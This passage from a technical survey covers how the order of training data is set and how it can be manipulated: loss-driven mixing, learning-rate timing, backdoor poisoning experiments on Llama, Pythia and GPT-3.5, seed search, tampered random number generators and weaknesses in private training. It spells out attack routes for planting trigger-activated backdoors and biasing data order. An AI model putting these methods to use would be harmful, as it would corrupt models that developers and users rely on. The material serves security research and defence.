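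The server gets each example's properties from a parser, code that scans the files once before training. Someone who changed the parser could also label forum posts as encyclopaedia articles, so that the posts entered training under the encyclopaedia's weight. The configuration file would still show the intended mixture. These possibilities follow from how the system works, and the paper does not report any attack on it.

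### Dynamic mixing

Some developers let the model's progress set the weights during the run. Adaptive Data Optimization (ADO), the algorithm that Böther and colleagues implemented in Mixtera, favours sources on which the model is improving quickly. For each source $k$, it fits a curve to the loss after $n$ training examples:

$$\hat{L}_k(n) = \varepsilon_k + \beta_k n^{-\alpha_k}$$

Here $\varepsilon_k$ is the loss that no amount of training would remove, $\beta_k$ sets the size of the removable part, and $\alpha_k$ sets how fast that part shrinks. The slope of the curve gives the speed of learning:

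$$-\frac{d\hat{L}_k}{dn} = \alpha_k\beta_k n^{-\alpha_k-1}$$

At every update, the training machines calculate the loss for each token, group the losses by source, combine the results across all ranks, and send them to the server. The server fits the curves at step 1,000 and refits them every 1,000 steps. It combines each source's learning speed, its starting weight, and a score for how much the source's recent share contributed to its own progress. It then averages the result with past weights and keeps every source above a minimum probability. The new mixture takes effect when the server makes the next chunk.

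The Mixtera experiments trained two models, with 1.6 billion and 3.6 billion parameters, on 125 billion tokens each. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible ending for a passage, ADO improved on the best fixed mixture, raising accuracy from 38.3% to 41.1% for the smaller model and from 41.9% to 44.9% for the larger. The weights of GitHub code and arXiv papers fell rapidly during training. Measured losses can therefore greatly change the mix of data a model trains on without anyone editing the configuration.

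Falsified losses would affect a source's weight only if they changed the slope of the loss curve. Adding 0.5 to every reported loss for one source would raise $\varepsilon_k$ by 0.5 and leave the learning speed unchanged. Reporting twice the true removable loss would double $\beta_k$ and therefore the estimated speed. The source's weight would probably rise by a smaller factor, because it is averaged with past weights.

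Several parties could try this. Engineers must modify the training code to record a separate loss for each source, and anyone who edits that code can alter those losses. A single compromised rank could also distort them, because the server receives only the combined result. A dataset publisher could supply text that the model learns quickly, such as thousands of pages built from one template, but cannot falsify the reported losses. Filters for near-duplicate text might remove the template pages. The paper tests none of these manipulations.

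Dynamic mixing also makes the order harder to reconstruct. Mixtera produces identical chunks when given the same query and mixture. When the losses set the mixture, an investigator needs a record of the mixture weights used for each chunk as well as the original query.

### The effect of timing in ordinary training

An experiment in the Mixtera paper comes close to isolating the effect of order. Böther and colleagues fine-tuned a vision-language model, built on a language model with 1.1 billion parameters, using 665,000 examples from six datasets. They generated 256 random mixtures, but every run used every example exactly once, so the runs differed only in when each example appeared and which examples it appeared with.

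The table compares the order based on the datasets' natural proportions with three of the better mixtures. ScienceQA covers science questions with pictures, TextVQA covers reading text in images, and GQA covers questions about scenes.

| Mixture | ScienceQA | TextVQA | GQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural proportions | 55.9 | 37.9 | 54.6 |
| No. 252 | 63.0 | 43.9 | 56.1 |
| No. 107 | 58.5 | 45.2 | 58.4 |
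| No. 155 | 57.1 | 42.4 | 57.1 |

The same examples produced differences of up to seven points. But the three mixtures were hand-picked for good results, and without repeated runs it is unclear how much of each gap is due to luck. The paper does not report the worst of the 256, which would be better evidence of what a hostile order could do. The experiment also used a small model and tested fine-tuning rather than pretraining.

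Pretraining experiments have found smaller effects on overall ability. Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining*, trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on 30 billion tokens, sorted from low to high quality. With a constant learning rate, the sorted order clearly beat a random one. The advantage shrank when the learning rate decayed, and shrank further when the decay lasted longer or ended at a lower value.

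This happens because the learning rate in SGD acts as a weight on the examples in each batch. In these experiments it fell from 0.003 to 0.00001 under the standard schedule, so the last batches, which contained the best data, had about 1/300 of the weight they would have had at the peak rate. Ending at about a third of the peak rate preserved more of the benefit of the ordering. The best combination, which also averaged the parameters of several late checkpoints, raised the average benchmark score by 1.64% over random order with a standard schedule, though only part of that gain comes from the order.

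Which order works better can depend on the learning rate. *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* compared schedules with the same total of mathematics and web text, in the 630-million-parameter model and a 2.99-billion-parameter one. With a constant learning rate, loss on mathematics was lowest when all the mathematics was saved for the end. When the learning rate fell throughout the stage, starting the mathematics earlier and mixing it with web text worked better. In all 19 sets of runs that varied when the rate began to fall, it was best to start lowering it well after the mathematics had entered training.

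The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar pattern. Its developers raised the share of curated data in the last 10% of training under two learning-rate schedules. The curated data helped with the warmup-stable-decay schedule, and that combination gave the best score of the four configurations (38.10). With a cosine schedule, the curated data slightly lowered the score. The developers suspect that the model needed time to adapt to the new data and that the cosine schedule's learning rate was by then too low.

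Not every change in order has a lasting effect. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) describes earlier results on curricula as mixed and reports that models trained in different orders go through the same broad phases of learning. The curriculum mainly changes which data the model is trained on in each phase.

### What a model remembers

Bergsma, Dey and Hestness measured memory across the whole run. After training, they tested the finished model on its own training batches, in the order in which it had read them. If $\mathcal{B}_t$ is the batch at step $t$ and $\theta_T$ the final parameters, their measure is

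$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{re}}(t) = \mathcal{L}(\mathcal{B}_t;\theta_T)$$

The resulting curve dips where the model retained its training data best. Finished models with 111 million to 3.9 billion parameters did about as well on early batches as on text they had never seen.

They then tested whether the dip shows where data have the most effect. For each of three learning-rate schedules, they trained ten models with 610 million parameters on 50 billion tokens, placing 5 billion tokens of code-rich text in a different tenth of the run each time. Loss on code was lowest when that text was placed where the curve was lowest. In one schedule, the learning rate dropped to 1% of its peak after 70% of training, and the best position was before the drop.

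AdamW, the most common optimiser for language models, helps to explain the shape of the curve. It shrinks the parameters slightly at every step, by an amount that depends on the learning rate $\eta$ and a setting called weight decay, $\lambda$. The final parameters are therefore a weighted sum of all the updates, in which update $i$ has the weight

$$c_i = \eta_i\lambda\prod_{j=i+1}^{T}(1-\eta_j\lambda)$$

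The product is the fraction of an update that remains after later steps shrink it. With a constant learning rate of 0.0003 and a weight decay of 0.1, an update 10,000 steps before the end keeps about 74% of its original weight, and one 100,000 steps before the end keeps about 5%. Late updates shrink less, but a small $\eta_i$ can outweigh that advantage. If the learning rate has fallen to nearly zero, the last updates start with almost no weight.

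Bergsma and colleagues combined these weights with a correction for how far into training each batch appears. They fitted the correction on models with 111 million parameters, and the predicted curves for models of up to 3.3 billion had a correlation of about 0.98 with the real ones. An attacker who knew the optimiser settings and the length of a run could make the same prediction before the run began. However, the curve measures retention of ordinary text, and the study did not test whether it also predicts retention of a backdoor.

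The method suggests one reason why extra mathematics at the end of training helped Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model but not the 405-billion-parameter version. The larger model's final phase covered 40 million tokens in batches of 16 million, or about three updates, while the learning rate fell from 0.0000008 to zero, so the extra data may have had little effect. The larger model may also have had less to gain.

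Small differences in where data appears near the end of training can matter too. In another experiment, Bergsma and colleagues trained a finished 3.9-billion-parameter model on 18 billion more tokens, including 1.3 billion with extra mathematics. Placing the mathematics halfway through worked slightly better than placing it last at each of three peak learning rates. *Straight to Zero* (2025) reports a similar general pattern. When the learning rate stayed constant or fell only tenfold, models fitted the last training data unusually closely. When it fell to zero, they did best on batches slightly before the end.

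### Poisoned data at the start, throughout or at the end

The best evidence on hostile timing in language models comes from attacks that alter content. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and placed 100, 250 or 500 malicious documents at random positions in the training text. The documents were meant to create a backdoor that made the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models read more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

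To test position, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter assistant model from Meta, on three kinds of examples:

- harmless requests with ordinary answers;
- harmful requests with refusals;
- harmful requests that end in a three-word trigger, with harmful answers.

The third kind is the poison, and each dataset contained equal numbers of the second and third kinds. The model learned to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger appeared. Training used batches of 32 for one epoch, with a constant learning rate of 0.00005 in the main experiments. The researchers either mixed the harmful examples with the harmless ones or put all the harmful examples, including the refusals, at the beginning or end of training.

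For mixed data, Souly and colleagues fitted a formula to the attack success rate, the share of triggered requests on which the backdoor worked. With $\beta$ poisoned examples in a dataset of $n$,

$$\text{success rate} \approx 0.86\,n^{-0.86^{\beta}}$$

With 20 poisoned examples, this gives success rates of 61% in a dataset of 1,000, 55% in one of 10,000 and 49% in one of 100,000. With 50, it gives about 86% at all three sizes. They caution that other formulas could fit the results equally well. The paper presents the results for blocks at the start or end mainly as graphs, which are described in words in the table below.

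| Position of the poisoned data | Constant learning rate | Falling learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed throughout | Most effective overall | About as effective as with a constant rate |
| All at the end | Very effective with 100 or more examples, ineffective with 20 | Ineffective |
| All at the start | Fades during later clean training | Mostly ineffective |

After 100,000 further clean examples, the attack's success rate fell to nearly zero, regardless of how many poisoned examples the model had seen at the start. At the stated batch size of 32, that is about 3,100 updates, not the 32,000 given in one of the paper's captions.

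The paper is inconsistent about small numbers of poisoned examples at the start of training. According to the text, 20 were enough at the beginning but not at the end, while a caption describes placement at the beginning as mostly ineffective. If the text is right, clean training made the backdoor harder to learn afterwards but did not fully remove one the model had already learned. This is supported by the fact that the attack at the end needed fewer poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 than in one of 10,000. Souly and colleagues have no firm explanation for the effect.

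They also studied whether it matters when in pretraining the poisoning happens, using saved checkpoints of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters. The backdoor made the model switch from English to German after a trigger. They resumed training from points about a quarter, half and almost all of the way through the original 143,000 updates, with only poisoned batches and the same low learning rate each time. The success rate was high after four batches in all three cases, and the amount of earlier clean text made little difference.

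Later training on clean text weakened this backdoor more slowly than the one in Llama. After five poisoned batches near the end of the run, the researchers trained the model on clean data for the remaining updates, just under 1,000. The backdoor's success rate declined roughly with the logarithm of the number of updates, so it fell quickly at first and then much more slowly. The two experiments differ in the model, the behaviour and the amount of poison, so they do not give a general rate of forgetting.

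### When late placement helps an attacker

These experiments support placing poisoned examples late when the learning rate is still high and little clean training follows. But in the Llama experiments, where the learning rate fell during training, the last position was a poor one, and an attacker would have done better to spread the poison through the dataset.

More poison can make up for a low learning rate. In the Pythia experiment, the attack worked at the lowest rate of the original schedule, but it used four full batches, or about 4,100 sequences. Souly and colleagues measured the trade-off more directly by fine-tuning GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public service. Dividing the learning rate by 16 raised the number of poisoned examples needed for a success rate above 80% from 20 to 90.

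Developers cannot rely on a low final learning rate to limit the influence of the last examples either. In *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) kept the learning rate constant after warm-up in models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. They present this as a way to improve models after fine-tuning, but it would also give the last examples full weight.

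The way poisoned examples are grouped into batches matters as well as their timing. In further Pythia experiments, half, a quarter or a tenth of the examples in each poisoned batch were malicious, and the attack needed more poisoned examples when the batches were denser. Souly and colleagues suggest that the model has to take a certain number of separate steps on poisoned data. If so, someone who controls the order would do better to spread a small supply of poison over many late batches than to pack it into one. Density made a difference only when each batch contained many poisoned examples, which is unlikely in an attack through public web pages.

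An attacker may benefit from placing poisoned examples early, because some clean training afterwards can make the backdoor harder to discover by accident. Just after poisoning, the Pythia model sometimes switched language in response to phrases that only resembled the trigger. Clean training quickly corrected this, but the real trigger kept working on many prompts.

Someone who publishes web pages cannot normally choose when a model trains on them, but someone who edits the mixture schedule can. The publisher of a dataset that developers reserve for mid-training can also do so indirectly. In the schedule that saves all the mathematics for the last 1,000 updates, anything hidden in the mathematics dataset arrives late without anyone changing the order. A document's position in a shard can have the same effect if the loader reads shards in sequence.

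### What post-training can undo

Even poison placed at the very end of pretraining is followed by post-training. Souly and colleagues tested a simple form of post-training on the poisoned Pythia model, teaching it to answer German questions in English. After 250 updates on 2,000 examples, the German backdoor had almost disappeared, whether or not the model had first gone through general instruction training. For GPT-3.5-turbo, about 100 such examples brought the backdoor's success rate below 30%.

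This test favoured the defender, because the training data directly contradicted the hidden behaviour. A developer who does not know about a backdoor has to rely on ordinary post-training to remove it. Souly and colleagues call the evidence on whether this works inconclusive. They cite a 2024 study by Zhang and colleagues in which backdoors that made the model produce gibberish survived post-training, while most of those that made it answer harmful requests did not. Safety training may explain the difference, because it teaches a model to refuse harmful requests but gives it little practice with a meaningless trigger.

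*Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeats two of the 2024 attacks on a model with about 1 billion parameters and notes that the gibberish backdoor survived when only 0.001% of the pretraining data was malicious. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) also cites Souly and colleagues as evidence that such behaviours survive post-training. Souly and colleagues' own results with the German backdoor suggest the opposite, and they state that they did not test realistic safety training.

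None of these results shows whether poison placed late in pretraining survives post-training better than poison placed early. An attacker who can reach the post-training data partly avoids this problem, because less training follows that could remove the poison. The Llama experiments apply most directly to that case. In them, whether a block of poisoned examples at the end worked depended on the learning rate during fine-tuning.

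## Seeds and random number generators

Most pipelines use a seeded shuffle, rather than the data mixture, to determine which training example goes in which batch. An engineer can get a completely different data order by changing the seed from 17 to 18 in a configuration file.

### How PyTorch shuffles

On a single machine, PyTorch's random sampler makes a new permutation at the start of each epoch. In version 2.1, PyTorch's *Source code for torch.utils.data.sampler* contains these steps, which apply unless the user has supplied a generator:

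1. Draw a 64-bit integer from the program's global random number generator.
2. Create a new generator and use that integer as its seed.
3. Call the function `randperm`, which uses the new generator to put the numbers from 0 to $n-1$ in random order.
4. Return those numbers one at a time, for the loader to group into batches.

Unless someone sets a seed, the global generator normally starts from randomness that the operating system collects, for example from the timing of keystrokes. With a seed set, the seed and the number of random numbers the program draws before each shuffle determine every data order in the run. Initializing the network's parameters also draws random numbers, so adding a layer usually changes the data order.

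According to PyTorch's *Fixed the error of generator in the RandomSampler*, an older version of the sampler created the new generator but did not use it in step 3. The shuffle was still random, but the integer from step 1 did not determine it.

The new generator uses the Mersenne Twister, whose internal state is a list of 624 32-bit numbers. PyTorch's documentation allows seeds up to $2^{64}-1$, but in the version 2.0.1 code hosted on Gemfury, the generator keeps only the lowest 32 bits of the seed as the first number and computes the other 623 from it. The seeds 5 and 4,294,967,301 therefore give the same shuffle, because they differ by exactly $2^{32}$. ferrotorch, a library that aims to reproduce PyTorch's generator byte for byte, uses the same seeding routine.

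`randperm` uses the Fisher–Yates shuffle. The code in Supermodel's *randperm_cpu Class* starts with the list 0, 1, …, $n-1$ and works from left to right. At each position $i$, counting from 0, it draws a 32-bit number, takes the remainder $r$ after dividing by $n-i$, and swaps the items at positions $i$ and $i+r$. For example, if there are four examples and the generator produces 10, 7 and 5, the remainders are 2, 1 and 1, and the final order is 2, 0, 3, 1.

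| Position | Draw | Remainder | List after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 mod 4 = 2 | 2, 1, 0, 3 |
| 1 | 7 | 7 mod 3 = 1 | 2, 0, 1, 3 |
| 2 | 5 | 5 mod 2 = 1 | 2, 0, 3, 1 |

The remainders are slightly uneven, because $2^{32}$ is rarely a multiple of $n-i$. With a million examples, some are about 0.02% more likely than others to come first. The gap would reach about 5% near 215 million examples, where the code switches to 64-bit draws. PyTorch also has a GPU version of `randperm`, which sorts the numbers by random keys, according to a source note quoted in *What algorithm does torch.randperm use on a GPU?*. The sampler's own generator runs on the CPU, so the sampler uses Fisher–Yates by default.

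Loader workers also need random numbers, mainly for transformations such as cropping. According to PyTorch's documentation, the main process draws a base seed and each worker adds its own number to it. If the base seed is 900, workers 0 to 3 start from 900, 901, 902 and 903. These seeds affect how an image is cropped but not when it appears, because the sampler runs in the main process. A streaming dataset has no such sampler, so the workers' seeds can affect the order too.

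### How many orders a seed can reach

A 32-bit seed can produce at most 4,294,967,296 different shuffles. That is more than the 479,001,600 permutations of twelve items but fewer than the 6,227,020,800 permutations of thirteen, so at least 31% of the orders of thirteen items never occur, whatever the seed. A generator that used all 64 bits of its seed would have too few seeds to produce every order of 21 items, which have about $5.1\times10^{19}$ permutations against $1.8\times10^{19}$ seeds. The number of permutations of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images has 213,237 digits.

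Being limited to $2^{32}$ shuffles is not a weakness for training. A run uses one permutation per epoch, and that permutation only needs to be unrelated to the content of the examples. If the $2^{32}$ shuffles behave like a random sample of all permutations, the average result over them will differ from the average over all permutations by about 1/65,536 of the usual variation between runs, since 65,536 is the square root of $2^{32}$.

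The small number of seeds makes the order easier to predict. A storage operator who sees which of a million examples the loader requests first could narrow the $2^{32}$ possible seeds to about 4,300, and the second request would usually leave only the right one. If testing a seed takes two microseconds, one processor core can test all $2^{32}$ in about 2.4 hours. The operator would then know the order of the rest of the epoch.

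### A faulty permutation in a large run

How a program converts a seed into a permutation matters more than the number of seeds. Marin, a project that began at Stanford and trains language models in public, had a problem with this conversion in 2025 while training a 32-billion-parameter model.

PyTorch's sampler stores the whole permutation, which takes at least 8 gigabytes for a billion examples. Marin's training software, Levanter, computes each entry when the loader needs it, and so stores nothing. At the time it used the formula

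$$p(x) = (ax+b) \bmod N$$

In the formula $p(x) = (ax + b) \bmod N$, $N$ is the length of the dataset, $x$ is a position in the training order, and $p(x)$ is the index of the example at that position. Every index comes up exactly once if $a$ and $N$ have no common factor greater than 1. With $N=10$, $a=3$ and $b=2$, the order is 2, 5, 8, 1, 4, 7, 0, 3, 6, 9. With $a=1$ instead, it is 2, 3, 4 and so on, which is the stored order from a different starting point.

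If $N$ is the prime number 1,000,003, the formula can produce about $10^{12}$ permutations, one for each choice of $a$ and $b$. That is more than 200 times the number of 32-bit seeds. But in every one of them, documents that are adjacent in the training order are $a$ places apart in storage. If $a$ is small and similar documents sit next to each other in the files, each batch fills up with similar documents.

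Marin had reached the last stage of training, 32,000 updates with a falling learning rate and more carefully selected data. Near update 190,000, the training loss moved to a new level and stayed there, although nobody had changed the data mixture. The loss on validation text, which the model does not train on, held steady. The developers, who had already begun to suspect the shuffle, concluded that the data had shifted and the model was sound. They believe Levanter had protected earlier runs from poor shuffles by sampling each source separately, which keeps the proportions of the sources constant.

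They went back to update 160,000 and repeated the stage with a Feistel permutation. This method splits the binary form of $x$ into two halves, $L$ and $R$, and repeats the following step several times:

$$(L,R) \;\rightarrow\; (R,\; L\oplus F_k(R))$$

$F_k$ is a scrambling function with a key $k$ that changes from round to round, and $\oplus$ compares two binary numbers bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. Anyone with the key can compute $F_k(R)$ again and recover $L$, so two positions can never get the same index. In *How to Construct Pseudorandom Permutations from Pseudorandom Functions*, Luby and Rackoff (1988) drew on the design of the Data Encryption Standard, a cipher with this structure, to turn pseudo-random functions into pseudo-random permutations. A data loader can use simpler scrambling than a cipher. In *Bandwidth-Optimal Random Shuffling for GPUs*, Mitchell, Stokes and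 colleagues use reversible functions for speed, because a formula can compute all positions at once, while each swap in a Fisher–Yates shuffle has to wait for the one before.

The shift in the loss did not return, and Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025) credits the new shuffle with fixing it completely. How much the old shuffle had hurt the model is less clear, because the developers had also replaced mathematics data that contained test questions before the average benchmark score rose from 63.0 in the first attempt to 65.2 in the second. The abandoned stage had used 1.07 trillion tokens, equal to a sixth of the final model's total, but the contaminated data were a reason to repeat it regardless of the shuffle.

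Marin's case was an accident, but an attacker who set $a$ and $b$ in such a formula could exploit the same weakness. With $a=1$, the model trains on the files in their stored order, and $b$ determines which part comes last.

### Searching for a convenient seed

With a good shuffle, nobody can pick an order directly by picking a seed, but it is possible to try many seeds and keep one whose order happens to be useful. Suppose an engineer wants five particular examples to appear in the last tenth of an epoch. In a random order each has a chance of one in ten of landing there, so all five do with probability

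$$\left(\tfrac{1}{10}\right)^5 = \tfrac{1}{100{,}000}$$

The engineer would need about 100,000 trials on average. That many trials succeed 63% of the time, and 300,000 succeed 95% of the time.

The trials take little compute because they require no training. *One RNG to Rule Them All* (Prabhu, Gan and Ghodsi, 2026) reports that PyTorch took 0.01 milliseconds to shuffle 1,000 items. At the same speed per item, 100,000 shuffles of 50,000 examples would take less than a minute. For a billion examples, they would take about twelve days on one core, or under three hours on a hundred. A formula such as Feistel's would make the search much faster. Because it runs backwards as well as forwards, the engineer could compute where the five examples land and ignore the others.

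The table gives the odds of achieving each goal with 50,000 examples in batches of 32. The last column gives the expected number of PyTorch's 32-bit seeds that would work.

| Goal | Chance per seed | Suitable seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Two chosen examples share a batch | 1 in 1,600 | 2.7 million |
| Five chosen examples fall in the last tenth | 1 in 100,000 | 43,000 |
| Twenty chosen examples fall in the last half | 1 in 1 million | 4,100 |
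| Three chosen examples share a batch | 1 in 2.7 million | 1,600 |
| Thirteen chosen examples appear in one exact order | 1 in 6.2 billion | 0.7 |
| Five chosen examples fall in the last hundredth | 1 in 10 billion | 0.4 |

For the last two goals, there may be no suitable seed. The odds also worsen quickly with more epochs, since one seed normally determines all the shuffles. The chance that a seed puts the five examples in the last tenth of three epochs in a row is 1 in $10^{15}$.

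Seed search can bias the positions of a large group of documents but not fully control them. Of 250 poisoned documents, about 125 would normally fall in the last half of the data. The best of a million seeds would put about 163 there, and the best of all $2^{32}$ seeds about 174.

Seed search cannot realistically produce a full ranking by loss like the one in the 2021 attacks on CIFAR-10, which sorted 50,000 examples. Even 13 examples can be ordered in more ways than there are 32-bit seeds. The attackers also learned the losses only during training, whereas a seed must be chosen beforehand. The large drops in accuracy from 2021 therefore do not show what seed search could do.

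Even if an attacker can find a seed that produces the order they want, that order may not help them. Souly and colleagues' Llama backdoor failed when there were only 20 poisoned examples and they all came last. Seed search is more promising when a few genuine examples matter a great deal, or when someone else's poisoned examples are spread too thinly. No experiment described so far has tested either case.

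An engineer could also train a model with each seed and choose one based on the results. For example, an engineer who trained 50 of the census models of Ganesh and colleagues could keep the one with the widest gap in error rates between women and men. That gap would typically be a little more than two standard deviations above the average. Honest researchers also often try several seeds and keep the best model. For a large language model, 50 full training runs would cost too much.

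A weak permutation function makes searching over seeds far more powerful. Suppose a seed sets the step $a$ in Marin's old formula and the dataset has about a million entries. Roughly one seed in 50,000 gives a step of 10 or less in either direction. With a global batch of 8,192, each batch would then come from a stretch covering at most about 8% of the dataset.

Someone who cannot change the seed may still be able to search if they can edit other code in the program. An extra random draw before training advances PyTorch's global generator and changes the seed that the sampler gets in step 1, so each added draw gives them another trial.

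The usual records do not reveal a seed search, because every example appears once, nobody has modified the sampler, and repeating the shuffle from the recorded seed gives exactly the order used in training. The search becomes useless if the developer must commit to a seed before knowing the dataset's final arrangement.

### Seeds that others can guess

A bad default can also reveal the seed to outsiders. Prabhu and colleagues examined the random number generators and seeding rules of thirteen software packages, including general training frameworks and tools for private and distributed learning. The table shows the defaults they report for some of these packages.

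| Software | Default source of the seed |
|---|---|
| PyTorch | The operating system's randomness; the system time on 32-bit Windows |
| TensorFlow | The operating system's randomness |
| NumPy | The operating system's randomness |
| Keras | The fixed text "global_seed" |
| TF.Keras, the TensorFlow version of Keras | A random number from 1 to 1 billion |
| JAX | None: the user must supply a seed |
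| TensorFlow Privacy, when adding noise to combined updates | The system time |

(For PyTorch, the paper's text limits the problem to 32-bit Windows, but its table lists Windows in general.)

Anyone who knows roughly when a program started can easily guess a seed taken from the clock. If the seed is in microseconds, an attacker who can place the start within a ten-second window has only ten million seeds to try, or about 23 bits.

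JAX's rule makes runs repeatable but leaves the choice of seed to the user, who may copy one from a tutorial. A fixed default text would be worse if it reached the generator unchanged, because everyone who kept it would get the same sequence.

The paper sorts attacks by target and, for each target, separates existing weaknesses from supply-chain attacks, in which someone plants malicious code in software that others install.

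| Target | What an attacker could change | What could suffer |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the seed | The seed | Performance, privacy, fairness |
| Library the framework depends on | The seed and the generator | The same, plus robustness and integrity (for example, through a backdoor) |
| Training framework | The seed, the generator and the functions that use them | All of these |

Prabhu and colleagues connect leaked seeds to the data-ordering attacks of 2021. Those attacks required control over the batches, but a leaked seed only lets an outsider predict the batches.

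A dataset publisher who can predict the shuffle can also control the training order. If a popular fine-tuning script always uses the seed 42, the publisher can compute in advance where the script will put each entry and arrange the file accordingly. To make an example come last, the publisher puts it in the slot that the shuffle sends to the end. The publisher could produce any order this way, including a full ranking by loss, and the file itself would look mixed. The attack works for only one epoch, because the next epoch uses another permutation, and it fails if the user filters out even a few examples first. The survey does not test this attack.

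### Tampering with the generator

An attacker who controls the generator has much more power over the order than one who controls only the seed. In a Fisher–Yates shuffle, the draws determine the swaps, and every possible permutation results from some series of swaps. The attacker could therefore choose draws that produce exactly the desired order, without changing the sampler's code. The draws need not look unusual, because many different numbers produce the same swap. With 50,000 examples, about 86,000 different 32-bit numbers lead to the same first swap.

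No published attack seems to have done this to a training order, but there is an example from another use of randomness. Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023), in *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, attacked randomised smoothing, a way to certify that small changes to an input will not alter a model's answer. The method adds random noise to many copies of the input, often around 100,000, and counts the answers. If $p_A$ is the share of the most common answer, $p_B$ the share of the runner-up, and $\sigma$ the strength of the noise, the certified distance is

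$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

$\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With $\sigma = 0.5$, shares of 90% and 10% give a certified distance of 0.64. If tampered noise kept the samples closer to the original input and the shares became 99% and 1%, the certified distance would rise to 1.16.

Dahiya and colleagues first replaced the Gaussian noise with noise from another distribution, which worked but was fairly easy to detect. They then modified PCG64, NumPy's default generator, so that one bit in every 64 was wrong. Software that turns random bits into Gaussian noise uses certain bits for specific purposes, such as choosing the sign, so a small change in the bits can change the noise a lot. The certified robustness was wrong by a factor of up to 81. The altered generator still passed the standard randomness tests from NIST,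 the US standards institute, at their default settings.

The attack targeted certificates, not data order, and its result does not carry over directly to shuffling. Suppose a Fisher–Yates shuffle of a million examples picks each item by taking the remainder of a 32-bit draw. If someone forced the highest bit of each draw to zero, the shuffle would remain almost perfectly uniform. Forcing the lowest bit to zero would distort it, because only even remainders could occur whenever an even number of items is left. But the distortion would be unrelated to the examples' content, so it would probably do little harm. An attacker who wants a particular order has to control many bits and know the dataset. The experiment is better evidence about detection, since it shows that a generator can pass standard tests and still serve an attacker. Prabhu and colleagues found no framework that runs a full set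 of such tests on its own generators, and they propose a tool, RNGGuard, to check generators during training.

### Private training

In differentially private training, an outsider who merely knows the data order can weaken the protection. The aim is that nobody who studies the result can tell whether a given person's record was in the training set. For any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record, and any set of outcomes $S$, a private method $M$ must satisfy

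$$P(M(D)\in S) \leq e^{\varepsilon}\,P(M(D')\in S)+\delta$$

A smaller $\varepsilon$ means more privacy. If $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0$, including a record can make an outcome at most 2.72 times as likely.

The usual method, DP-SGD, limits the size of each example's gradient and adds random noise to every update. It also draws batches by Poisson sampling, in which each example enters each batch independently with probability $q$. A record that is not in the batch cannot affect the update. Suppose that an update satisfies the definition with $\delta = 0$ when the record is certain to be in the batch. Write $P'$ for the probability of an outcome without the record. With the record in the dataset, the probability is at most

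$$q\,e^{\varepsilon}P' + (1-q)P' = \left[1+q(e^{\varepsilon}-1)\right]P'$$

If $\varepsilon = 1$ and each batch includes 1% of the data on average, the factor falls from 2.72 to 1.017. Much of the privacy therefore comes from uncertainty about whose data was in the batch.

PyTorch's default shuffle makes the batches in an epoch depend on each other. When a shuffled epoch is divided into 100 batches, each record has a 1% chance of being in any particular batch, but it must be in exactly one, so a record missing from the first 99 is in the last. Under Poisson sampling with the same 1% chance, the batches are independent, and a record has a 37% chance of missing all 100. Calculations that combine the privacy loss of many Poisson batches rely on that independence, so the proof does not support reporting the Poisson $\varepsilon$ when a developer shuffles the data instead.

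Under either method, if someone can work out the batches, the uncertainty is gone and the factor for the update that used the record returns to 2.72. Private training therefore needs a cryptographically secure generator, one whose output no feasible calculation can distinguish from true randomness. The Mersenne Twister does not qualify, because an observer who has seen enough of its output can reconstruct its state.

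The added noise needs the same protection. Prabhu and colleagues describe a weakness in TensorFlow Federated, software for training a shared model on many participants' data. The software derives the seed for its noise from the server's clock and changes the seed predictably each round. A malicious participant who narrowed down the server's start time could try the ten million possible seeds, reproduce the noise and subtract it.

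Of the packages in the survey, only Opacus and Diffprivlib offer secure randomness for the noise. Opacus, which adds private training to PyTorch, leaves it off by default because it is slower, and recommends switching it on for the final run. The component that supplies the secure randomness has had no update since 2021 and needs extra effort to work with newer versions of Opacus and PyTorch.

Existing privacy audits may miss an insecure generator. Prabhu and colleagues ran the auditing tool DeltaSiege ten times at each of six privacy settings, on noise from secure and ordinary generators. At the strictest setting, with Opacus's protection against rounding errors on, it reported three violations for the secure generator and one for the ordinary one. With the protection off, it reported nine for the secure generator and ten for the ordinary one. The tool detected the rounding errors, but its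 results were about the same for both generators.

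## Order files written before training

A training system can compute its shuffled order once and store it in an order file, a list of example identifiers that the loader follows, instead of recomputing the shuffle from a seed each time it starts. Someone who can edit that file can choose the order directly, without searching for a seed that produces it.

### Why developers compute the order in advance

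An order file makes it easy to resume a run exactly. If training stops after update 5,000, the loader can continue from update 5,001 in the list without restoring the state of a random number generator. Chen and colleagues, who studied training jobs at ByteDance, describe one that restarted four times within 111 minutes of debugging. ByteDance also tests recent checkpoints on separate machines while training continues, and over 30 days it found 156 critical regressions this way across 19 pretraining tasks. After a bad result, engineers can return a run to an earlier point and use the order file to repeat the same updates on the same examples.

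Order files also make experiments easier to compare, because two runs that follow the same file differ only in the setting under test. Böther and colleagues want this to hold even when the runs use different numbers of GPUs. A list of global batches meets this requirement if the loader divides each batch among the available ranks.

Shuffling in advance also saves time at startup. Megatron-LM, NVIDIA's open-source software for training large language models, normally has one process build the order while the others wait. This leaves 4,095 GPUs idle on a job with 512 machines, according to NVIDIA's *Data Loading at Scale*, which recommends building the files beforehand for large jobs.

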